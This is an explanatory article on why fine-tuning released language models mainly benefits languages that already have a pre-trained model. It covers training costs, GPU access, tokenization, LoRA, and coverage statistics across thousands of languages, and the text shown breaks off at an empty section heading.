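# Uneven access to pre-trained language models: why the benefits of fine-tuning depend on which languages have a released model

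## What are pre-training, fine-tuning and a released model?

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each word that might come next in a passage or fill a gap in it. Chatbots and translation systems run on such models. Developers build language models in stages. The first, pre-training, takes so much text and computing that few organisations can pay for it. The later stages take far less, so most people who work with language models start from one that somebody else has pre-trained and published. How well this works depends on the language, because a typical model is trained on plenty of text in some languages but none in most others.

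Suppose a small team at a maternity clinic wants a tool that sorts patients' text messages, so that a nurse sees a message about bleeding before one about opening hours. The messages are in the team's own language. Zhang, Guo and colleagues built a tool of this kind in Kenya, where the non-profit Jacaranda Health was receiving about 1.1 million messages a month when they described the work in *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya*.

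### How developers build a model

Before any training, developers choose how to cut text into tokens, the pieces that a model reads and writes as single units. A token can be anything from one byte to a whole word. Whole words make poor tokens for Polish or Turkish, where one word takes many forms and the list of tokens becomes enormous, and for Chinese, which does not put spaces between words. Single characters keep the list short but turn every sentence into a long sequence, which makes training harder. Ruder, Czapla and colleagues explain in *Efficient multi-lingual language model fine-tuning* that most developers therefore compromise by keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones into parts. The documentation for Google's model BERT, *BERT* (2018), gives the example of "johanson", which becomes "johan" and "son".

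The tokenizer cuts text into tokens. Developers build it from a sample of raw text and then leave it fixed. If the sample contains little or no text in the clinic's language, the tokenizer tends to split that language's words into many small tokens. The average number of tokens per word is called fertility.

The model is a network of simple calculating units. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. Weights make up nearly all of the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The parameters start out random. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million of them, and current models often have many billions.

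Pre-training gives the weights useful values. BERT's developers hid 15 per cent of the words in a large body of text and had the model guess them; most recent models are trained to predict the next token instead. After wrong guesses, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. Nobody has to label the text, since it already contains the answers, but developers use a lot of it. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (Miranda, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 232 papers, cites recent models trained on about 6 trillion and 20 trillion tokens. The result of pre-training is a base model, which can continue or complete a patient's message but has not been given a list of clinic topics or taught which ones are urgent. Training a model this way from random weights is called training from scratch.

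Zhang and colleagues started the Kenyan project with a downloaded model, XLM-RoBERTa, which Facebook had pre-trained on about 100 languages, including Swahili and English. It handled sentences in either language well but did worse on the patients' messages, which mixed the two within a sentence and used slang and abbreviations. The researchers therefore repeated the same kind of guessing exercise on 939,819 unlabelled patient messages. Training an existing model further on raw text is called continued pre-training. Here it adapted the model to a style of writing, but developers also use it to add a language.

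The researchers then fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task, using examples labelled with the right answer. Helpdesk staff had sorted 107,714 messages into 58 categories, such as back pain or abdominal bleeding, and the researchers trained the model on four fifths of them and kept the rest for testing. The tool estimates the probability of each category for a new message, combines these estimates with risk scores set by medical experts, and moves the riskiest messages to the top. On the test messages it reached a weighted F1 score of 0.774. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. In early field tests the tool cut the helpdesk's workload by about 12 per cent.

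Fine-tuning on example instructions and good replies can also turn a base model into a chatbot. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this kind of training mostly draws out and formats abilities that the base model already has, and adds little raw capability. If that is right, the clinic team has a problem when the base model has seen almost nothing in the team's language, because a few thousand labelled messages would have to teach it both the language and the task.

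### Released and closed models

Zhang and colleagues could do all this because Facebook had put XLM-RoBERTa's weights online. A released model, also called an open-weight model, is one whose weights anyone can download. The download usually includes the tokenizer. BERT's, for example, contains the weights, a vocabulary file and a settings file. A team that adopts a model therefore also takes on its developers' choice of how to split words, though it can change the tokenizer if it does further training.

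Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access to a model, from models only the developer can use to fully open ones. Some developers publish the weights and little else. The clinic team can then run and fine-tune the model on its own machines, but it cannot check how much text in the team's language the model was trained on. Other developers attach a licence that limits use. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for instance, forbids certain applications, so a team building a medical tool would have to read the terms first.

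The fullest kind of release adds the training code and data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes such a release from the Swiss model family Apertus. The weights and code are under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use, and all the training datasets are public. A team can look up what the model was trained on and could in principle repeat the training with its own language added, if it found the money. *The Open Source AI Definition*, from the Open Source Initiative, reserves the term "open source" for models that come with their code and information about their data. Many models that people loosely call open source are only open-weight.

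A closed model stays on its owner's computers. Users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API), a connection over which one program sends text to another and gets text back. A clinic's team could send each patient's message to the owner's service and ask for its topic, without having to train anything. But the messages would leave the clinic, and the owner could raise the price or withdraw the model. Some owners sell fine-tuning as a service, but they keep control of the weights and the tokenizer.

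A small released model, once fine-tuned, can outperform a closed one on a narrow task. Zhao and Samey, in *Enhancing Maternal Healthcare*, fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-2 to separate urgent from non-urgent maternal-health messages, and it did better than OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. This result covers only one task, and the closed models of 2026 are far stronger than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

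### Several languages in one model

XLM-RoBERTa is a multilingual model, which means its developers pre-trained a single set of weights on many languages. One reason to do this is cross-lingual transfer, an improvement in one language that comes from training on another. Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo gives the example of Spanish and Portuguese in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025). The two share vocabulary and structure, so a model can use what it has learned from one to improve in the other.

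In the extreme case, the clinic team would fine-tune a multilingual model on labelled English messages and then run it on messages in the team's own language, without any labelled examples in that language. Researchers call this zero-shot transfer. Ruder and colleagues were sceptical of it. They argued that it can fail altogether when the two languages are very different, and that anyone who has messages to sort could label some of them.

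A model of fixed size has to fit all its languages into the same parameters, and past some point each added language lowers the quality of the others, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality. Miranda and colleagues note that regional models may cover 10 to 20 languages, and that adding more risks lower quality in each.

Fine-tuning a released model that covers a language does not always work better than older methods. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Rwanda's health authorities exchanged text messages with patients isolating at home, mostly in Kinyarwanda. In *Natural language processing to evaluate texting conversations between patients and healthcare providers*, Lester, Manson and colleagues (2025) used 2,791 labelled conversations to compare fine-tuned versions of four released models that covered Kinyarwanda with older methods based on counting words or letter sequences. On the original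 messages, the older methods did better for seven of nine topics. After a professional translator put the non-English conversations into English, fine-tuned English models did better for eight of the nine. Some of that change may be due to the translation, which may have tidied up spelling and slang, rather than to the quality of the models.

### What "low-resource" means

Researchers often describe languages such as Kinyarwanda as low-resource. Here the term means a language with little digital text, few datasets and few tools, whatever its number of speakers. Researchers in the field use it much more loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, examined the titles and abstracts of about 80,000 papers on language technology and found the label, or a similar one, applied to 1,073 languages, ranging from a few hundred speakers to over a billion. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's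 Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, identified four things authors have in mind when they use the term: a language's social and political position, its human and digital resources, the existing data and linguistic knowledge, and how much say its speakers have over the technology.

A language can have many speakers but few resources, or the reverse. Koyejo contrasts Swahili, which has 200 million speakers but too little digitised material, with Welsh, which has far fewer speakers but extensive documentation. In *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!*, Hämäläinen (2021) objects to calling any language with millions of speakers low-resourced. He would never apply the term to Finnish, which has about 5 million. He argues that where so many people write, the material exists and researchers should collect it. This is fair for Finnish, but less convincing where people write mostly in a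 different language from the one they speak every day, or where nobody will pay for the collecting.

Released models do cover some low-resource languages. Swahili, for example, was in XLM-RoBERTa's pre-training data, and the Kenyan tool depended on that. But when Massoud and Ahmadi scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the corpora, models, tests and reference works available for them, nearly three quarters scored below 10.

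### The promise of cheap reuse

The idea that one expensive round of pre-training could serve everybody took hold with BERT. Devlin and Chang (2018) announced its release in *Open Sourcing BERT* and wrote that most researchers in the field would never need to pre-train a model of their own. The models they released that day were English-only; Google added a Chinese and a multilingual one the next day. The documentation described pre-training as "a one-time procedure for each language", which means somebody still has to carry it out for every language.

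In *Evaluating Language Model Finetuning Techniques for Low-resource Languages*, Cruz and Cheng (2019) collected a training set of 39 million tokens from the Tagalog Wikipedia, built a tokenizer and pre-trained several models for Filipino. They then fine-tuned the models to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. One version of BERT was right 88 per cent of the time when fine-tuned on 20,000 labelled reviews, 84 per cent with 2,000 and 65 per cent with 200. With 200 reviews, a lighter kind of model, ULMFiT, did no better than chance.

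Cruz and Cheng concluded that pre-training needs only raw text, which they called "virtually abundant even in low-resource settings", and that researchers can then fine-tune the same model cheaply as often as they like. The second conclusion has held up well. The first was reasonable for Filipino, which had a Wikipedia of about 75,000 pages, but it does not apply to the thousands of languages with hardly any text online. Cruz and Cheng also had help with pre-training, the expensive step, from a Google programme that gave researchers access to its chips.

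In *MultiFiT*, Eisenschlos, Ruder and colleagues (2019) expressed the broader hope that pre-trained models might "bridge the digital language divide" and bring language technology to the world's other 6,000 languages. They added in a footnote that pre-training happens once and fine-tuning is much cheaper, so the cost of pre-training is spread over all later uses, but that someone has to train a new model from scratch for a language the model does not cover.

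They made that new model small. A MultiFiT model learns one language from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in a few hours on a single graphics chip. When the researchers tested it on sorting news articles in seven languages other than English, with 1,000 labelled articles per language, it beat Google's multilingual BERT in all seven. Skipping the Wikipedia stage and training only on text from the task itself lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. This is encouraging for the clinic team, because it suggests a plain sorting task with enough labels may not need much pre-training. But the seven languages were German, Spanish, French, Italian, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, which were also the first seven for which the group released models.

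The footnote now seems slightly too strict, because continued pre-training has become a common way to adapt an existing model to a new language. Miranda and colleagues report that developers of Southeast Asian and Japanese models have relied on it. But continued pre-training also costs money and requires text in the language. This raises the question of how much fine-tuning can help people whose language nobody has yet paid to add to a model.

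## How much more does pre-training cost than fine-tuning, and who can pay for it?

The cost of training a language model, at any stage, depends mostly on how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it reads. Engineers estimate the amount of computing with a short formula:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working back through the network to find out how each weight should change takes about four. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, but it comes close. For the larger of the two original Apertus models, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, it gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *Apertus*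 (2025), the Swiss team's first technical report, gives 6.74 × 10²⁴.

N is the same when fine-tuning a model as when pre-training it, so N cancels and the ratio of the two costs is the ratio of their token counts.

### A worked example

Suppose developers train a model with 8 billion parameters on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Suppose also that each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU. Developers usually measure training time in GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour). An H100 rented for about $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

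| Stage | Tokens | Operations | GPU time | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 500,000 hours | about $1.5 million |
| Continued pre-training | 10 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 333 hours | about $980 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 20 minutes | about $1 |

Pre-training here costs 1,500 times as much as continued pre-training and 1.5 million times as much as fine-tuning. It would take one GPU 57 years, so in practice a developer needs about a thousand GPUs running together for three weeks.

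Ten million tokens is a realistic amount for a narrow task. The Kenyan maternity helpdesk had about 86,000 messages for training. If they averaged 30 tokens each and training went through the full set four times, the total would be roughly 10 million tokens.

But many languages don't have ten billion tokens of text. The training set that Cruz and Cheng collected from the Tagalog Wikipedia had 39 million. One pass over it with the 8-billion-parameter model would take 78 minutes and cost less than $4, or a few times that if the tokenizer split Tagalog words into many pieces. For a language with this little text, the shortage of text limits pre-training long before the cost of computing does.

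The rental price is the least certain figure in the table. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October the average for completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The average gives more weight to large rentals, so a small team would probably pay closer to the advertised price. At $3.53, the pre-training run costs nearly $1.8 million and the fine-tuning run still costs little more than a dollar. Prices also change quickly. EconoTimes recorded a small weekly rise for the H100 in late November, at about the time The Information published *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. But a price change scales the cost of all three stages equally, so the ratios between them stay the same.

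### When fine-tuning is not so cheap

A ratio of 1.5 million to one describes a small fine-tuning job on a model with a very large training set. More ambitious adaptations cost much more. In *AI's Never Just One Thing*, Jernite and Luccioni (2026) estimated that the computing for Qwen-2.5, a general-purpose base model with 1.5 billion parameters, cost about $410,000. Further training on mathematics cost about $25,000 more and produced Qwen-2.5-Math. Weibo then spent $7,800 turning that into VibeThinker, a model for specific mathematical and coding tasks. The base model therefore cost about 50 times as much as the last step, but $7,800 is still a lot of money for a small university department or a clinic.

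Turning a base model into a general assistant can take even more. Training and evaluating the first 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a fully open American model family, took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s. About nine of those days went on post-training, which covers all the fine-tuning after pre-training. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the team ran each stage several times with different settings. After the release, the team continued its best run of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and learns from their scores, for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. That extension alone took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $330,000 at $2.95 an hour. The formula also understates the cost of this kind of training, because the model must write answers before it can learn from them.

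People who call fine-tuning cheap usually have in mind a job like sorting messages by topic, which costs almost nothing. Fine-tuning a chatbot to reason well about any subject costs a great deal.

### Fitting the model into memory

Even a 20-minute job needs enough GPU memory to hold the model while it trains, and small teams often lack the memory even when they can afford the rental time. The usual training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for the gradient (the direction in which the weight should move), and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 128 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and a good gaming card has 24.

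In 2021 researchers at Microsoft introduced a way around this, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA. It leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small addition to them. The weights of one layer form a grid, W, with *d* rows and *k* columns. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in this grid. LoRA instead learns two thin grids, B with *d* rows and *r* columns and A with *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is a small number called the rank. The layer then uses W + BA. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 16, W has about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together have 131,072, less than 1 per cent as many.

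The frozen weights need no gradients or running averages, so they take only 2 bytes each, or 16 gigabytes for the whole model. A typical set of adapters, as developers call the added grids, has perhaps 40 million parameters and needs another 0.6 gigabytes. With some room for the text itself, fine-tuning can fit on a gaming graphics card. Developers can shrink the frozen weights further by storing them at lower precision, at about half a byte each.

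LoRA saves much less arithmetic than memory. Each training step still runs the model forward and passes the errors back through every layer, so the arithmetic falls only by about a third, from 6ND to roughly 4ND. The adapters also have few adjustable parameters, which makes them better suited to learning a task or a style than a large amount of new material, such as a language that barely appears in the model's training data. Because LoRA needs a finished base model, it has lowered the cost of fine-tuning for people whose language a released model already covers, but has done little for anyone who has to pre-train first.

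### What documented models cost

Few developers publish their training costs, but those behind fully open models usually do. The table below compares some of their runs at the same rate of $2.95 an hour, which is not necessarily what each developer paid. The Apertus models were trained on a different Nvidia chip, the GH200, in a public supercomputer, and Olmo's developers assumed $2 an hour, for a total of $2.75 million.

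| Run | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| *Apertus 1.5*, 8 billion parameters: continued pre-training on about 4 trillion tokens | 225,000 | $0.7 million |
| *Olmo 3*, 32 billion parameters: all stages up to the first release | 1.4 million | $4.1 million |
| *Apertus 1.5*, 70 billion parameters: continued pre-training on about 2 trillion tokens | 1.5 million | $4.4 million |
| *Apertus*, 70 billion parameters: pre-training on 15 trillion tokens | 6 million | $17.7 million |

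Continued pre-training is cheap only when the amount of new data is small. It appears twice in this table, at hundreds or thousands of times the $980 cost of the worked example. The Apertus team used trillions of tokens of continued pre-training to teach its models to handle images and sound and to improve them generally.

The table also suggests that the worked example underestimates the cost of pre-training. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, continued pre-training of the smaller Apertus model should have taken 133,000 GPU-hours but took 225,000. The larger one took about two and a half times as many GPU-hours as the formula predicts at that speed. If the model in the example trained as slowly as the smaller Apertus model, pre-training it would cost about $2.5 million.

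Jernite and Luccioni estimated costs for a wider range of models, erring on the high side for open ones. Their estimates range from $250,000 for SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, to $4.5 million for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and as much as $35 million for Kimi-K2.5, one of the largest open-weight models at the time. For two closed models from 2025, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, they cite estimates of $218 million and $334 million.

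They conclude that most useful AI development does not need the budgets of the largest companies. Models with about 20 to 32 billion parameters, they argue, cost between $1 million and $20 million to train, which hundreds and perhaps thousands of companies could pay from their research budgets. They are right that pre-training is affordable for more than a few American and Chinese firms. But a company will only spend the money if it expects customers, and a language whose speakers are few or poor may not look like a promising market.

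Small models can be cheaper still. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a model of about 2 billion parameters that took about 22,500 GPU-hours to train. According to its subtitle, a "poor lab" did this for less than $5,090 using RTX 5090s, which are gaming cards. If other groups can repeat this, many universities could afford to pre-train a small model, though they would still need enough text.

### What the formula leaves out

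The formula counts the operations in one successful run. The 6 million GPU-hours for Apertus exclude time spent loading weights and time lost to early performance problems, failures and downtime. The team estimated that repeating the run on a working system, allowing for such overheads, would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, which is nearly 50% more. Olmo's developers lost at least a day of their final five-day reinforcement learning runs to instability.

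Developers also use computing to decide what to train on. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose the mix of training data, used thousands of small trial models with 30 to 100 million parameters. Each trial took at most a few GPU-hours, and pre-training one model with a billion parameters took 233. The reported experiments took about 34,000 GPU-hours in total, and the whole project took about 51,000, including preliminary work and failed jobs. For Apertus 1.5, the two continued pre-training runs account for about a fifth of the 9 million GPU-hours allocated to the project. Jernite and Luccioni report that, where developers disclose computing beyond the main run, the main run still makes up at least half of the total. The Apertus allocation suggests that the share can be lower, although the hours used may differ from the hours allocated.

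A country that bought enough GPUs for pre-training would still need a large team to use them. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, Nvidia and HPE prepared Alps, one of Europe's largest supercomputers for open science, for the first Apertus models. They had to clear storage bottlenecks and stabilise the network that connects the GPUs. Coles and colleagues call the result the first of its kind for academia at 70 billion parameters. The report on Apertus 1.5 credits more than 120 people.

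Evaluation takes people too. To check translations, including those into Swiss German dialects and varieties of Romansh, the Apertus team asked bilingual people to compare the output of four models and rate each translation from 0 to 100 per cent, without knowing which model had produced it. The team found these raters among the authors and their professional contacts. Finding raters this way is much harder for a language with few speakers in universities or technology companies.

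Few developers publish a full budget, but the American start-up Arcee has said that its 400-billion-parameter Trinity-Large cost less than $20 million, including data and staff (cited by Jernite and Luccioni).

Fine-tuning also requires labour that is easy to overlook. Labelling the Kenyan helpdesk's more than 100,000 messages would have taken about 300 hours at ten seconds each, while training a model on them could cost about a dollar. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an unfinished draft, puts the computing for fine-tuning at around $10,000, against $10 million for training from scratch. It adds that computing can be either a significant or a negligible expense compared with other setup costs, such as a data pipeline and a test set. Cheap computing therefore removes one obstacle for the clinic team, but someone still has to label the data.

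### Sharing the cost

The case for released models rests on dividing the large cost among many users. If pre-training costs F, each adaptation costs m and n teams adapt the model, the cost per use is

F/n + m.

Jernite and Luccioni estimate that pre-training Qwen3 8B cost about $4.5 million, and they counted nearly 1,000 fine-tuned versions of it on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Divided among 1,000 versions, pre-training costs $4,500 per version. If each adaptation costs $7,800, like Weibo's last step, the total is $12,300 per version. With only ten versions, the pre-training share rises to $450,000 and the total to $457,800. A cheaper fine-tuning method such as LoRA would make almost no difference to the second total, because adaptation accounts for only $7,800 of it.

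The 1,000 teams don't actually pay $4,500 each. Alibaba paid F for its own reasons, and the others pay only m. Dividing F by the number of uses matters to anyone deciding whether a model for a particular language is worth pre-training. A ministry or foundation that expects ten projects to use the model has to justify $450,000 for each. The number of uses depends on how many developers work on the language as well as how many people speak it, and a language with 50 million speakers may have very few such developers.

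There are two ways to improve these odds. A multilingual model pools the uses of all its languages, so a language with ten projects benefits from the thousands in English or Chinese, though the languages must then share a limited number of parameters. Continued pre-training reduces F. In the worked example it cost about $980, or $98 for each of ten uses. If collecting and cleaning the text cost another $50,000, the share for each use would still be only about $5,100. A language therefore does not need a thousand projects to justify the expense, provided there is enough text and a released model that can learn from it. This is a good reason to doubt the strongest version of the claim that fine-tuning only helps speakers of languages already covered.

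### Who had the GPUs in 2021

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of researchers' access to computing from July 2021, before the chatbot boom. The organisers sent an online questionnaire to members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, and posted it on Twitter. Within 17 days, 312 people had answered. Students made up 38.5 per cent of respondents, academic postdocs and group leaders 34.3 per cent, and industry researchers 24.7 per cent.

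In the survey, 229 people answered an optional question about how many GPUs they could use. About 62 per cent had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had more than 100 each, up to 3,000, and together had access to 85.6 per cent of the roughly 11,200 GPUs reported. The 87.8 per cent of respondents with the fewest GPUs had 9.7 per cent of the total between them. More than half of all survey participants had been unable to run an important experiment in the previous year because they lacked computing, while 36.2 per cent had no such trouble.

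Eight GPUs are enough for a lot of fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues cite work in which one gaming card took about seven minutes to fine-tune a version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on roughly 400,000 sentences. They also cite a method for pre-training BERT in 24 hours on eight GPUs. Pre-training the model in the worked example would take seven years on eight H100s, which are much faster than most GPUs of 2021, while continued pre-training on 10 billion tokens would take less than two days. Lee and colleagues concluded that many researchers could only fine-tune, and only where somebody had released the weights. Three quarters of respondents thought their work would benefit if developers released small versions of their models alongside the large ones.

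In the survey, researchers at large companies reported more GPUs than other groups, and a test across five job groups suggested a difference somewhere among them. But when Lee and colleagues compared the groups two at a time, no difference was statistically significant, and they found no evidence that industry as a whole had significantly more computing than academia. Researchers at small companies had some of the lowest numbers of GPUs but the least trouble running their experiments. With 229 answers split five ways and a few people holding thousands of GPUs, a real gap could easily have gone undetected. Still, the survey does show that a job in industry did not guarantee access to a large cluster.

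### Where the computing is

Nobody who answered the survey was in Africa. About 46 per cent of respondents were in the Americas, 40 per cent in Europe or the Middle East and 14 per cent in Asia or Oceania. Lee and colleagues thought this split was too uneven to compare regions, and warned that their sample did not represent the field. The lack of African replies might reflect who was on the mailing list as much as who had computers. The survey is also five years old.

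More recent evidence on geography is mostly indirect. Miranda and colleagues count 21 countries with more than 100 living languages, 12 of them low- or lower-middle-income. Papua New Guinea, Nigeria and Chad have many languages and some of the lowest rates of internet use. People there therefore put less text online for developers to train on, and have more difficulty using models that run in distant data centres. Miranda and colleagues borrow the term "low-resource double bind" for communities short of both data and computing. In the regions they discuss, the cheapest smartphones can cost the poorest fifth of people up to 48 per cent of a month's income, so many could not run even a small model on their own device.

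A team does not need GPUs nearby, and none of these figures counts how many a country has. Researchers in Lagos or Port Moresby can rent an H100 in another country for a few dollars if they have a connection that can download 16 gigabytes of weights, a payment method the provider accepts and permission to send their data abroad. A modest grant can therefore cover most fine-tuning and some continued pre-training. Most such teams could not afford a $1.5 million pre-training run, wherever the GPUs are.

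Teams that can afford their own machines may also have trouble getting them. In late November 2026, EconoTimes reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, as the United States tightened controls meant to keep advanced chips from China. A university there with the budget for a cluster might still have to wait for one or rent computing capacity from abroad.

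## Which languages have a released model?

Google's multilingual BERT covered 104 languages in 2018. Wang, Ruder and Neubig (2022) pointed out in *Expanding Pretrained Models to Thousands More Languages via Lexicon-based Adaptation* that this was about 1 per cent of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. For several years, most general-purpose models covered a similar number or fewer. Massoud and Ahmadi count 99 languages for XLM-RoBERTa, 107 for Google's mT5 and 46 for BLOOM, which a large international group of researchers released in 2022.

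*Aya Model* (2024) describes an instruction-following model for 101 languages, built with more than 3,000 collaborators from 110 countries. Its successor, Aya-23, covered only 23. According to *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026), the team cut the list because covering so many languages had lowered the model's performance, an example of the curse of multilinguality. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reports that Tiny Aya, a later model in the family with 3.35 billion parameters, covers more than 70 languages.

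Other recent language counts are much higher. Alibaba reports 201 languages and dialects for its Qwen3.5 models, up from 119 for Qwen3. The additions include Hawaiian and Fijian. Massoud and Ahmadi count 1,849 languages for Apertus and 1,833 for mmBERT, a small BERT-type model. The developers of both models trained them on FineWeb2, a collection of web text in 1,871 languages, which explains why the two totals are close.

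All of these models work with text. Omnilingual ASR, which Miranda and colleagues list as covering more than 1,600 languages, turns speech into text. A clinic could use it to transcribe voice messages but would need another model to sort them. Omnilingual MT handles text in 1,681 languages, but it is built for translation.

### Three meanings of "covered"

A model can cover a language in three senses: its training text included the language, its developer lists the language as supported, or someone has tested the model in it. The same model can cover a language in one sense but not another.

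Google has published test results for fewer languages than it says Gemma 4 supports. *Google releases powerful Gemma 4 models*, a post on Google's developer forum, lists over 140 languages in pre-training and over 35 with "out-of-the-box" support. The introduction to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the model card (the page that describes a model to its users), instead lists "multilingual support" for over 140. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has speech transcription results for 12 languages and a single combined score on MMMLU, a set of exam questions translated into 14. Alibaba says one of its Qwen3.5 models supports 201 languages, but the Qwen team's model card reports a test score averaged over 29, which does not show how the model did in the weakest of them.

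Massoud and Ahmadi's index allows the same comparison for the world's languages as a whole. Of its 8,168 languages, 22.5 per cent appear in at least one of nine large text collections, and 29 per cent are listed for at least one of eleven multilingual models. Only 210 languages, or 2.6 per cent, appear in any of nine benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. More languages have a model than a text collection mainly because of Omnilingual MT, the only model listed for 499 languages. The benchmark figure is probably somewhat low because the index leaves out tests made for a single language family.

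A language counts as part of a web collection once a language-identification program has recognised it there, whether on a million pages or a handful, so its presence in the training text can mean very little. The number of models that list a language is still somewhat informative. Massoud and Ahmadi compared this number with how well several systems translated Bible verses into and out of the language. Across 807 languages, the rank correlation was 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rank order. For reading comprehension in 112 mostly better-resourced languages, it was 0.57.

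In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) call the practice of advertising long lists of languages "representation washing", a term they take from an earlier audit of web-crawled text. They argue that the lists inflate coverage statistics while speakers of smaller languages still get poor results, particularly in fields such as healthcare and education. They also argue that the lists do harm, because a ministry or foundation that believes a large company's model already handles a language has less reason to pay for a local project.

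The criticism applies best to claims of "support" without test results. Tiny Aya's list of 70 languages is modest by current standards, yet *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that the model did markedly better in the best-resourced languages than in the rest. But a long list has some value to people who intend to train the model further, because a model trained on even a little text in a language may give them a better start than one trained on none.

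### How models are spread across languages

Developers' lists show which languages a few large models cover. Occhini and colleagues looked more broadly, counting the models of any kind and the datasets that Hugging Face listed for each of 6,003 languages. They included living and dead languages for which someone has recorded at least one word and a location. Their counts came from archived copies of the site from December of each year from 2020 to 2025.

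The number of models falls steeply from the best-served language downwards, in a pattern known as a power law. If *k* is a language's rank, with English at 1, the number of models is roughly

C / *k*^α

where C is a constant and α (alpha) sets how steep the fall is. When α is 1, the second language has half as many models as the first and the tenth has a tenth as many. This case is called Zipf's law, after the linguist who found it in the frequencies of words.

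Occhini and colleagues needed two values of α for models, which makes the curve a "broken" power law. Down to about rank 116, α is 0.89, so the language at rank 100 has about an eighth as many models as the one at rank 10. Beyond that, α is 1.69, so the language at rank 1,500 has about one forty-ninth as many as the one at rank 150. The bend falls at Maithili, a language of India and Nepal. Almost all the languages above it are official languages of a state or an international body, with schools, publishers and government offices that produce text. Occhini and colleagues conclude that the bend separates languages with institutional support from those without it. This is plausible, though the exact rank comes from where two fitted lines cross, and a language at rank 120 is not much worse off than one at 110.

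English does not fit the curve at all. It has about ten times as many models as the pattern predicts.

Occhini and colleagues also summarise the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 when every language has the same number of models and close to 1 when a single language has nearly all of them. They found a value of 0.910, which would be the same if 9 per cent of languages shared all the models equally and the other 91 per cent had none. South Africa, one of the most unequal countries in the world, has a Gini coefficient for income of about 0.63.

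Some of the count for small languages comes from multilingual models, because a model that lists 200 languages adds one to each language's total. When Occhini and colleagues counted only models and datasets made for a single language, the coefficient rose to 0.966, the value it would have if 3.4 per cent of languages shared all of them equally.

*Shoulders of Giants* (Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues, 2024) sorted 6,419 languages into six classes by how much data each had. The median language in the top class had 2,601 models on Hugging Face, compared with a few hundred in the middle classes and three in the second-lowest class. The lowest class contained 6,135 languages, most of which had no models.

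### Is the gap widening?

The gap between languages in the number of released models is widening in absolute terms. English gained up to 50,000 models in a single year. Languages at the bottom of the ranking, such as Kuanyama in Namibia and Angola and Wolaytta in Ethiopia, gained an average of 4.15 models a year.

Occhini and colleagues go further and write that the divides are "widening exponentially", but their evidence for this is more mixed. If every language's total doubled each year, the gap between English and Wolaytta would grow exponentially even though their shares stayed the same. One of their measures, the typical distance between the yearly figures for models and a plain Zipf curve, rose from 0.42 in 2020 to 1.13 in 2023 and then fell to 0.67 in 2024. The safest reading is that the distribution became extremely unequal within a few years and has stayed that way.

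Another estimate tracks how many people speak a language that at least one ready-to-use chatbot supports. This number rose steeply almost from the start because developers add many languages at once, whereas mobile phones and personal computers spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. But the estimate counts all speakers of a language as soon as one chatbot includes it, counts bilingual people more than once, and includes closed models such as GPT-4.5. It is therefore a better measure of how fast companies added languages than of how fast people began to benefit.

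### Speakers, institutions and Bibles

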